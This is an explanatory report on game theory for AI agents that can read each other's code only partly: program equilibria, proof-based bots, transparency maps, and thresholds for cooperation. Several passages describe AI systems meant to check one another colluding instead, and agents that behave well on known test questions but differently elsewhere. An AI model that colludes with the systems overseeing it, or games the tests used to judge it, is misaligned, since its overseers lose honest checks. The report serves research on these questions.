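# Cooperation between AI agents that can see each other only partly

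## The Prisoner's Dilemma and agents that read each other's code

Cooperation under partial transparency is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It arises when two agents act for different people or organisations and each knows only partly how the other makes its choices. For example, an AI purchasing agent bargaining with a supplier's AI sales agent might know which company trained its counterpart, or have a record of the counterpart's earlier deals. Researchers want to know when such knowledge makes it rational for a self-interested agent to cooperate, and when it only lets one side take advantage of the other.

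Most of the theory concerns two extreme cases, in which an agent either sees only the other's past actions or reads the other's complete program before acting. Both cases start from the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the story about prisoners comes from Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

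| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives the other player 2, and a player who defects gives itself 1. A player's total is therefore 2 if the other cooperated, plus 1 if the player itself defected.

Defecting gives a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection therefore *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. So two players who each look after their own payoff both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Either player can gain 1 by switching from mutual cooperation, and if only one player cooperates, that player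 can gain 1 by switching to defection.

Even a player who knows that its partner will cooperate no matter what does better by defecting. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating earns 2*q* on average and defecting earns 2*q* + 1, so defecting earns 1 more for every *q*, including *q* = 1. Guilt or a damaged reputation doesn't change this, because the payoffs should already include any such effects that the players care about. A player could have a reason to cooperate if its partner's choice depended on its own, but nothing creates that dependence in a single game between strangers who can observe nothing about each other.

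### When agents see only past actions

When the same two agents play repeatedly and see each other's earlier moves, each can respond to what the other did. If both know the number of rounds in advance, the standard argument still ends in defection throughout. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists therefore usually assume that after each round there is a fixed chance *p* of another, called the *continuation probability*, so the players never know that a round is the last.

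The best-known strategy for this game is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod described in the early 1980s, but came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication two decades later.

With the payoffs above, cooperating with tit-for-tat is the better choice when the probability *p* of another round is above one half. Each defection gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, because tit-for-tat then defects in response. Defection therefore loses on average when 2*p* is greater than 1. The same calculation applies to each defection separately, so it covers complicated plans as well as simple ones. At *p* = 0.9, a steady cooperator expects 20 in total and a steady defector 12. At *p* = 0.3, the cooperator expects about 2.9 and the defector about 3.4.

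This requirement is modest, but meeting it does not guarantee cooperation, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*. Mistakes can also undermine cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players each make the wrong move 1% of the time, a single mistake sets off a long run of alternating retaliation, and their long-run average payoff falls to 1.5 per round, the same as for two players who toss coins. Cooperation depends on future rounds, so an agent that meets a stranger only once has nothing to lose by defecting.

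### Reading the whole program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a game that is played only once, in which each player picks a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's full text as input, and the two programs then choose the moves. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers decide whether to open some of their private disk space to public use.

The people who choose the programs are the *principals*. The Prisoner's Dilemma that the programs play is the *base game*, and the contest between submitted programs is a *program game*. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs from which neither principal gains by submitting a different program.

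A program can change the outcome by cooperating if the other program's text is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) described this program, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate and earn 2 each. If one principal substitutes a program with different text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the substitute can earn at most 1. Switching therefore lowers that principal's payoff by at least 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium in a game played exactly once.

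Defection is still dominant in the sense that it would add 1 to a program's payoff if the other program's move stayed the same. But a program that defects against CliqueBot must have different code from CliqueBot. CliqueBot reads that code and defects in response, which lowers the program's payoff by 2. Tit-for-tat also punishes defection, but here the punishment is certain and comes in the same round.

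CliqueBot is too strict to be very useful in practice. Critch points out that an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment (text that the computer ignores), makes the original defect against it. The same happens if one principal writes in C++ and the other in Python. Both principals meant to cooperate and wrote programs that deserved cooperation, yet each gets 1. Barasz and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of acceptable partners, but then somebody has to work out beforehand who belongs on it.

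CliqueBot checks the other program's text, even though its behavior is what matters. One way to test behavior is to run the other program, but two programs that run each other never finish unless they have a built-in way to stop.

### Cooperation by proof

The alternative is to reason about the other program without running it. The FairBot of Barasz and colleagues cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. This definition requires an unlimited search for proofs. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that can be run as a program because it gives up after checking every proof up to *k* characters long. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

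No opponent can exploit DupocBot, that is, defect while DupocBot cooperates. DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program will cooperate. If the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, the other program does cooperate, so DupocBot never receives the payoff of 0. Deceptive or deliberately tangled code gains nothing, because DupocBot defects if its search finds no proof.

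Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. They do so even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither contains an instruction to go first. Over several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that both proof searches would run out and both programs would defect.

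The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It concerns formal systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself. The system can therefore prove "if it has a proof, it is true" only about statements that it can already prove. This is surprising because that seems like a harmless thing to prove about any statement, even a false one.

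Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose that *P* had a proof. Then each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and its code would make it cooperate too, so *P* would be true. This argument uses only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out and thus prove that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, *P* does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

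Critch and colleagues sketch the proof for this case, which may help readers who feel that the theorem relies on a trick. The proof begins with a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If *S* has a proof, then the programs cooperate."

1. Suppose *S* has a proof. The system can then also prove that *S* has a proof, and by combining that with *S* itself it can prove that the programs cooperate.
2. A proof that the programs cooperate makes them cooperate, because that is how their code responds to such a proof.
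3. So if *S* has a proof, the programs cooperate. But that is just what *S* asserts, so this reasoning is a proof of *S*.
4. *S* therefore has a proof, and by *S* the programs cooperate.

The self-reference replaces the endless chain ("this program proves that the other proves that this one proves...") that most people expect to make the search fail. When proof length is limited, the argument must also fit within *k* characters. Critch proved a version of the theorem that allows for this limit, and when *k* is too small to complete any proof, the two programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since written out the theory of such length-limited programs in Lean 4, a proof checker that verifies its theorems by machine.

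None of this depends on the programs cooperating by default. Critch and colleagues also describe DupocBot's reverse, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other for large *k*, by the same theorem with the two moves swapped, even though one would expect them to cooperate more readily than two DupocBots.

A pair of DupocBots is a program equilibrium. DupocBot never cooperates while its opponent defects, so no opponent can earn 3 against it, and the most one can earn is 2. Cooperation also survives the changes that break it between CliqueBots. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate, and so do some that use different formal systems. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the main proof-based designs cooperate with one another and, with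 suitable settings, with a program that simulates its opponent. CliqueBot defects against all of these programs, and they defect against it.

From a purely selfish point of view, FairBot has one weakness, which is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which adds a second test that the other program must also provably defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it exploits the program that always cooperates. Full transparency thus protects programs that cooperate on the right condition but hurts a program that cooperates with everyone.

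### The folk theorem and the obstacles to full transparency

Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that code-reading makes stable. Which outcomes are stable depends on each player's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1, because a player whose partner always defects can get at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs exactly when some choice of strategies, including random ones, yields those payoffs and every player gets at least their minimax payoff. Economists call results of this type *folk theorems*, and a similar one holds for the repeated game.

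The proof extends CliqueBot. Every principal submits the same program, which contains an agreed plan and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, everyone follows the plan. If one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it.

The plan need not be fair. Suppose it tells the first program to always cooperate and the second to cooperate 60% of the time. The first principal then gets 1.2 on average and the second gets 2.4. The first principal cannot do better by switching programs alone, because any other program triggers defection and gets at most 1. The plan remains an equilibrium as long as the second program cooperates at least 50% of the time. At 50%, the first principal gets 1, the same as under mutual defection, and the second gets 2.5. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 1 against one that defects regardless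 of the code it reads.

Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, count this abundance of equilibria as one of three obstacles to relying on full transparency. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no equilibrium gives anyone less than 1. In other games, where players can hurt one another more than they would in any equilibrium of the base game, threats written into code can keep some or all of them much worse off than they would be without transparency. Even two principals who both want to cooperate have to settle on the same terms. If one submits Tennenholtz's construction with mutual cooperation as the plan and the other submits it with the 60% plan, the texts differ, so each program punishes the other and both principals get 1.

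Learning systems also have difficulty using this much information. When the agents are neural networks, the "program" is the network's weights, so at least one of the two networks has to read at least as many parameters as it has itself. Most successes of machine learning involve networks that are orders of magnitude larger than their inputs. Proof search does not avoid the problem, because it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

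Language models have reduced this obstacle, at least for ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the Python source of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. In further experiments, language-model agents wrote programs for one another to read, revised them from round to round, and reached approximate program equilibria. But the agents could read only each other's short scripts, not the models that wrote them. This is enough when the script makes the moves, but it doesn't help when the model makes them itself.

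The remaining obstacle is that full transparency hardly ever occurs. Each side must be able to read the other's program and be sure that it is the one that will run. Barasz and colleagues identify this "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" as the most artificial part of their setup. According to Duclaux and colleagues, others can ordinarily query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or an agent knows little more about its counterpart than that both belong to the same model family or come from the same company.

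## What partial transparency is, and when it changes anything

A purchasing agent that knows only which company trained the seller's agent still has some evidence about how that agent will behave. Duclaux and colleagues represent such evidence as a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every program that the other principal could have submitted. Each program receives this belief as input instead of the other program's code. The purchasing agent might receive a belief that gives 70% to DupocBot and 30% to a program that always defects, and it has to choose its move based on that belief.

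### Transparency maps

A *transparency map* is the rule that determines, for each program one principal might submit, which of these beliefs the other side's program receives. Each direction has its own map, because a buyer may learn more about a seller than the seller learns about the buyer. Both principals know the list of permitted programs, which is finite and always includes one program that cooperates and one that defects regardless of input.

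A constant map produces the same belief for every program, so a program always receives the same input and makes the same move. Choosing a program is then the same as choosing whether to cooperate or defect, as in the base game. An exact map assigns probability 1 to the program that the other principal submitted. Receiving this belief is equivalent to reading the code, so the game is the same as the program game and has the same cooperative equilibria.

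Under partial transparency, a map reveals something about the other program without always identifying it. The belief the map produces doesn't have to be accurate. A map can give a high probability to a program that nobody submitted, and a program that relies on such a map will misjudge its opponent.

Transparency can add cooperative equilibria to the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every map, for the same reason as in the program game.

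### Coarse signals and noisy signals

A *coarse* signal always gives the same reading for several different programs. Suppose company A sells one agent that keeps its agreements and another that breaks them, and a buyer can see only the company's name. The buyer can't tell which agent it faces by looking again, because the reading is "company A" every time.

A *noisy* signal can give different readings of the same program by chance. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) studies players who each commit to a code of conduct, a rule for what to do after each possible signal. Each player then privately sees a reading of "same code" or "different code", which is sometimes wrong. Suppose it wrongly shows "different" 10% of the time when the codes match, and correctly shows "different" 90% of the time when they don't. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma,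 two players who cooperate on "same" and defect on "different" earn 1.9 each on average. A player who switches to always defecting earns 1.2, because the partner now cooperates only 10% of the time. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, though false alarms lower each player's average payoff by 0.1.

If a signal is noisy but informative, an agent that switches to defection raises the chance that its partner sees a bad reading, and several independent readings would raise that chance further. But if a coarse signal gives a defector the same reading as a cooperator, switching to defection doesn't change what the partner sees.

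Economists have applied a similar idea to people. *Translucent Players* (2016) describes players who believe that if they planned to cooperate and then changed their minds, another player would notice with some probability and stop cooperating too. This belief alone can explain several regularities in experiments on social dilemmas, even if the players are wrong about how easily others read them.

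The transparency maps of Duclaux and colleagues are deterministic. A belief of 70% to 30% expresses uncertainty, but a given program always produces that same belief. The maps therefore describe coarse signals well but noisy ones only indirectly.

### Changes that the other side cannot see

If an agent can change how it acts without changing what the other side sees, the other side cannot make its own behavior depend on the change. Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive, and each possible move, there is another permitted program that

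- produces the same belief in the opponent as the original program does, and
- plays the chosen move on the belief received.

One example is an agent that others know only from its answers to a fixed set of test questions and that can act differently on any other input.

When both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. (An equilibrium is *pure* if each principal picks one program without randomising.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection, however much the signals reveal about other things.

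The proof starts with a pair of programs in equilibrium, one submitted by a buyer and one by a seller. The buyer has a best reply to the move the seller actually makes. Because the buyer has undetectable deviations, some permitted program makes that reply when given the belief the buyer's current program receives, and looks the same as the current program to the seller's program. If the buyer switches to it, the seller's program receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move. The buyer's new program also receives the same belief as the old one, because that belief depends only on the seller's program, which hasn't changed. The switch can therefore change only the buyer's move.

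If the switch raised the buyer's payoff, the original pair would not have been in equilibrium. So the buyer's original move must have been a best reply to the seller's, and by the same argument the seller's was a best reply to the buyer's. Two moves that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, principals can reach any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game by submitting programs that always make the equilibrium moves.

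The argument applies to each player separately. If only the buyer can deviate undetected, the buyer's move must still be a best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defection. The seller then does better by defecting too, since cooperating with a defector yields a payoff of 0. One player's ability to deviate undetected therefore rules out cooperation in a pure equilibrium, even if the other player's code is completely open.

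The proof does not extend to principals who randomise. A buyer who faces a random mix of seller programs doesn't know which belief their own program will receive. For each belief, the condition supplies a suitable substitute, but it may not supply a single substitute that defects on all of them.

Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, analyse a nearly opposite condition. A game *permits detection* if, whenever all players have chosen the same code of conduct, any switch by one of them is certain to give the others a reading that never appears otherwise. Any combination of strategies that gives all players at least their minimax payoffs can then occur in equilibrium. The same is true in Tennenholtz's program games, which are a special case of the model. Most real signals probably meet neither condition, because they reveal some changes and hide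 others.

### An example with three programs and two readings

This version of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example permits only three programs. Cooperator always cooperates and Defector always defects. Conditional receives a reading, either blue or red, and cooperates only if it is blue. The table shows three coarse signals and what each program earns against Conditional under each.

| Programs that read blue | Conditional earns | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
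|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional and Cooperator | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional and Defector | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional only | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Two Conditionals are in equilibrium if no other program earns more than 2 against Conditional. This is true in the top row because the signal identifies Defector, even though it doesn't distinguish Conditional from Cooperator.

In the middle row, Defector shares the blue reading. This could happen if the reading showed only which company made a program, and the same company made Conditional and Defector. When Conditional sees blue, it assigns equal probability to facing a copy of itself and facing Defector. It cooperates, so a principal who submits Defector against it earns 3. Mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium left.

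All three signals carry the same amount of information, since each sorts the three programs into a pair and a single program. The important difference is whether they group Defector with Conditional. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves a general version of the bottom row. A signal with two values can support the same outcomes as the full code, namely any in which both players get at least their minimax payoffs, provided that one of the values appears only when both principals have submitted the agreed policies.

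The middle row also shows that undetectable deviations are not necessary to bring back the base game, although they are sufficient. The condition requires every group of programs with the same reading to include at least one program for each move. The middle row doesn't meet it, because Cooperator is the only program with a red reading. Three programs with two readings can never meet the condition, but four can, for example if each of two companies makes one program that always cooperates and one that always defects.

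The top row has a weakness that appears only over time, because Cooperator earns as much as Conditional and nothing stops principals from drifting towards it. If a share *c* of possible partners are Cooperators and the rest are Conditionals, Defector earns 1 + 2*c* on average, while the others earn 2. Defector therefore earns more than the others once Cooperators make up more than half of possible partners.

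### How cautious a program should be

A program that receives a belief needs a rule for acting on it. Duclaux and colleagues provide one by adapting programs from the fully transparent game. For each possible opponent, the adapted program checks whether the original program would cooperate if it were certain of facing that opponent. It then adds up the probabilities of the opponents that pass this check, and cooperates if the total is at least α, the *caution parameter*.

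Suppose that an adapted DupocBot believes that its opponent is another DupocBot with probability 60%, a program that always cooperates with probability 25%, and one that always defects with probability 15%. The first two pass, so their probabilities add up to 85%. The adapted DupocBot cooperates if α is 0.8 and defects if α is 0.9.

If α is 0.8 and the opponent is the defector, DupocBot gets 0 and the defector gets 3. This could not happen under full transparency, where DupocBot's proof is about its actual opponent. The proofs are still correct, but they are about the candidates on the list, and the actual opponent may be a candidate that failed or may not be on the list.

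Even a caution of 1 does not always make DupocBot safe. Each proof shows what a candidate does when it is certain that it faces this exact DupocBot, but in the actual game the candidate's belief may be much vaguer. So even if DupocBot has identified its opponent perfectly, the opponent can still defect because it has not identified DupocBot. To be safe, DupocBot needs to know both which program its opponent is and what that opponent can see.

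### The experiment

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much transparency cooperation needs, using eight programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. DupocBot and CUPOD search for proofs. The other four run their opponent against simple test programs. For example, TitForTatBot cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot, so it needs no history of earlier rounds. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1. Cooperating therefore lowered a program's own payoff by 1, as in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, but raised its opponent's by 3 instead of 2.

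The researchers first worked out all the equilibria under full transparency, including those in which principals randomise. These fall into three groups, in which mutual cooperation happens always, never, or 11 times in 18. DupocBot is the only program that both principals choose in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each chooses it at least one ninth of the time.

They then simulated *replicator dynamics* to find out which equilibria a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot all survived.

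The researchers blurred the programs' view of one another using two measures of the distance between programs. The behavioural distance is the number of the eight opponents against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one. Each belief gives the most weight to the program actually submitted and less to programs further away, and a "temperature" setting controls how quickly the weight falls.

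Agents can behave alike without being equally friendly. DupocBot makes a different move from DefectBot against only three of the eight opponents, but differs from CooperateBot against five. So in a blurred view, a careful cooperator looks more like a defector than like an unconditional cooperator.

To compare the two kinds of signal, the researchers calculated the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that each map removes:

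*t* = 1 − *H*(*B* | *S*) / log₂ *N*

Here *B* is the opponent's program, drawn with equal probability from *N* programs, and *S* is a single random draw from the resulting belief. *H*(*B* | *S*) is the uncertainty about *B*, in bits, that remains after seeing *S*. Identifying one of eight programs takes 3 bits. At *t* = 0, *S* gives no information about *B*, and at *t* = 1 it identifies *B*.

The researchers varied *t* in steps of 0.01 and gave all eight programs the same caution. Full cooperation was impossible at low transparency and became an equilibrium at a sharp threshold:

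| Caution α | Threshold, behavioural signals | Threshold, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at *t* = 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, where a draw reveals about 1.4 of the 3 bits, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reached it. In both families, full cooperation remained an equilibrium at all higher levels, and populations kept selecting it even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium too. The researchers treat this cooperation as collusion because they are concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check one another.

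Syntactic signals needed less transparency than behavioural ones up to a caution of 0.7, and more at 0.8 and 0.9. So even within this experiment, knowing *t* is not enough to predict whether agents will cooperate. The same is true in the small example above, where all three signals have *t* ≈ 0.58 but one supports only defection.

### What the thresholds depend on

Much of the sharpness comes from the caution rule, because a program's move changes only when its total crosses α. The result for a caution of 1 follows directly from how the researchers built the maps. Below full transparency, every belief assigns some probability to every program. Every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of the eight, so its total never reaches 1 and it always defects.

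Programs that follow the caution rule also don't use all the information they have. No two of the eight programs make the same moves against all opponents, so with behavioural signals each one produces a distinct belief whenever *t* is above zero. A program could therefore recognise its own copy even at *t* = 0.01 by comparing the belief it received with the belief the copy would produce. This is possible at such a low level because the programs receive the whole list of probabilities, while *t* measures what one random draw from it would reveal. Cooperation fails below the threshold because of how the programs interpret their beliefs. The theorem does not explain the failure, since no player in these games has undetectable deviations once *t* is above zero. Outside a simulation, differences that small would probably be lost in noise.

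The payoffs probably matter too. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) found a different sharp threshold in *Parametric Open Source Games*, where agents have full access to each other's parameters. Each agent adjusts a single number that controls how likely it is to cooperate, and a coupling strength γ sets how strongly the other agent's behavior responds to that number. In the paper's main example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a small increase in an agent's cooperation directly lowers its payoff by 1 per unit and raises it by 2γ per unit through the other agent's response. Selfish learners that start with an even chance of cooperating therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above one half. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues used, the threshold would be one third. Todorov and colleagues left partial and noisy transparency to future work, so nobody has yet shown how the two papers' thresholds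 are related.

The researchers chose the small library of programs by hand. They repeated the analysis with three other libraries under full transparency, and between 97.5% and 100% of populations reached full cooperation. They did not repeat it under partial transparency, where a new program would also change everyone's beliefs. The principals could not choose how cautious their program was, although a real principal would want to.

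Cooperation did not always rise with transparency, even in the main results. With behavioural signals, populations never settled in three narrow ranges of transparency below the threshold, such as *t* = 0.13 to 0.15 at a caution of 0.8. They cycled among four programs, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time on average. Slightly more transparency brought back complete defection.

A more serious exception concerns DupocBot's match-ups with two simulating programs, DBot and EBot. Nobody yet knows how these match-ups turn out, because the outcomes depend on an open question in logic about how long a proof must be to show that a proof search will fail. The researchers assumed that the necessary proofs are too long for DupocBot to find. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels,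 fully cooperative equilibria appeared at some low levels of transparency, disappeared as transparency increased, and returned as it increased further.

There is no general proof that more transparency helps, and it may not always do so. A more informative signal makes a switch to defection easier to detect, but it also changes every program's input, and programs that used to cooperate may defect in response. PrudentBot, for example, defects against an unconditional cooperator once it can identify one.

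Duclaux and colleagues leave the question open and point to a related result. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies large populations of players who, after each game, see only part of what happened and keep acting on any belief that this feedback does not contradict. In that model, more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibria because fewer mistaken beliefs survive it. In program games, going from no transparency to full transparency enlarges the set. The effects differ because feedback arrives after the moves and can only correct beliefs, while a program receives its signal before moving and can base its move on it.

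## How accurate a signal has to be

An agent that judges its partner from imperfect evidence will sometimes refuse to cooperate with a partner that would have cooperated, and sometimes cooperate with one that defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that this report uses as its running example, a short calculation shows how many of these mistakes agents can make and still sustain cooperation.

Suppose each program tests the other before moving, and the other either passes or fails. The program Conditional cooperates if the other program passes and defects if it fails. A copy of Conditional passes with probability *h*, and a program that always defects passes with probability *l*.

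### The condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma

A player gets 2 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if the player itself defects. When two Conditionals meet, each cooperates with probability *h*, so each earns 2*h* + (1 − *h*) = 1 + *h* on average. A defector facing Conditional always gets 1 for defecting and gets 2 more whenever it passes, so it earns 1 + 2*l* on average. So a principal has no reason to replace Conditional with a defector as long as *h* is at least 2*l*.

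With *h* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.4, Conditional earns 1.9 and the defector earns 1.8, so cooperation holds even though the test passes two in five defectors. If *l* rises to 0.5, the defector earns 2.0, so cooperation fails.

The average payoffs are the same whether or not the two sides' readings are independent, because each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does. Independence affects only how often both cooperate. With *h* = 0.9, both cooperate 81% of the time if the readings are independent and 90% if they always agree.

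More generally, let cooperating cost a player *c* and give the other player *b*, with *b* greater than *c*. Compared with mutual defection, Conditional gains (*b* − *c*)*h* and a defector gains *bl*. Cooperation then requires

*h* / *l* ≥ *b* / (*b* − *c*)

In the running example, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the ratio must be at least 2. If cooperation gives the other side ten times what the cooperator gives up, a ratio of about 1.11 is enough, so the test can be barely better than chance. If it gives the other side only 10% more than the cooperator gives up, the ratio must be at least 11.

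Only the ratio of *h* to *l* matters, so a test can support cooperation and still be nearly useless. With *h* = 0.1 and *l* = 0.04, Conditional earns 1.10 and a defector 1.08, so two copies of Conditional are in equilibrium, but they hardly ever cooperate. A test with *h* = 1 and *l* = 0.6 never fails a copy of Conditional, yet it doesn't support cooperation.

Repeating an inaccurate test can sometimes make it accurate enough. With *h* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.6, Conditional earns 1.9 and a defector earns 2.2. If Conditional requires two passes in a row and the errors are independent, the pass rates fall to 0.81 and 0.36, so Conditional earns 1.81 and the defector earns 1.72. Repetition doesn't help when the same cause produces the error every time, as with a defector whose developer trained it on the test questions.

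That example also shows that *l* depends on which defectors are available as well as on the test. A principal who wants to defect will pick the available defector most likely to pass, so *l* has to be that program's pass rate. If it passes as often as Conditional does, the ratio is 1 and no benefit is large enough. The undetectable deviations of Duclaux and colleagues correspond to this case in this model. A principal might also switch to a program that defects only slightly more often. Then it matters how quickly the pass rate falls with each small increase in defection, as it does with the noisy similarity scores of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*.

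### Gauthier's translucent agents

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar comparison in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he asks whether a purely self-interested person would choose to become someone who keeps agreements. Gauthier's *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by defecting. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what benefits it most at the moment of acting. Gauthier calls people *translucent* if others can judge their type more accurately than chance but not with certainty.

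The argument doesn't rely on reputation. In an earlier lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*, printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Gauthier applies it even to someone who will face such a dilemma only once. If people could read each other reliably, a conditional cooperator would do better than an egoist with other conditional cooperators, and no worse with egoists. When people can misread each other, the advantage depends on how well cooperators identify both types and on how common cooperators are.

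*Morals by Agreement* puts this into an inequality. It sets the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the victim's payoff at 0. Mutual defection pays *u*′ and mutual cooperation pays *u*″, which is larger. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward one, who exploits the mistake.
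- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Both types get *u*′ unless something else happens. A constrained maximizer gains *u*″ − *u*′ with probability *rp*, by cooperating with another, and loses *u*′ with probability (1 − *r*)*q*, by falling victim to a straightforward maximizer. A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u*′ with probability *rq*. The constrained maximizer therefore does better if

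*p* / *q* > (1 − *u*′) / (*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′ / [*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

Dividing the payoffs in the running example by 3 puts them on Gauthier's scale, with *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3. The inequality then simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.15, their ratio is 4. When half the population are constrained maximizers, the ratio has to exceed 3 for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With the original payoffs, they earn 1.225 on average and straightforward maximizers earn 1.15. When only a quarter are constrained maximizers, the ratio has to exceed 5. Constrained maximizers then earn about 1.04 and straightforward maximizers about 1.08, because constrained maximizers meet fewer people they can cooperate with and more who can exploit them.

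*p* requires both people to read each other correctly, so if each does so 90% of the time, independently, *p* is 0.81. Gauthier's formula treats the remaining cases as mutual defection, but in most of them one person cooperates while the other misreads the situation and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, revises the model to allow for this accidental exploitation. In the running dilemma, counting these accidents raises the average payoff between two constrained maximizers from 1.81 to 1.9, because payoffs of 3 and 0 average 1.5, while mutual defection gives each only 1. The 1.9 is the 1 + *h* of the earlier calculation.

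With these accidents included, the requirement for the pass-or-fail test becomes

*h* / *l* > 1 + 1/*r*

When everyone else is a conditional cooperator, *r* is 1 and the threshold is 2, as before. But a signal that can sustain cooperation may be much too weak to start it. The test with *h* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.4 can sustain cooperation, but it favours cooperators only if they already make up more than 80% of the population. With *l* = 0.1, the share needed falls to one eighth.

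Franssen also objects that Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers, not to rational actors who are all choosing. The inequality does take *r* as given. If everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* results from their choices, and a population of conditional cooperators and a population of defectors can both be stable. Two principals who submit programs to each other are in this position, so the inequality can't determine which outcome they will reach.

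### Looking cooperative and defecting

One objection is that the best disposition is to seem cooperative but defect. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes the point about promises. Being trustworthy is good for us because others will then make agreements with us, but it would be even better to appear trustworthy and break our promises whenever that benefited us.

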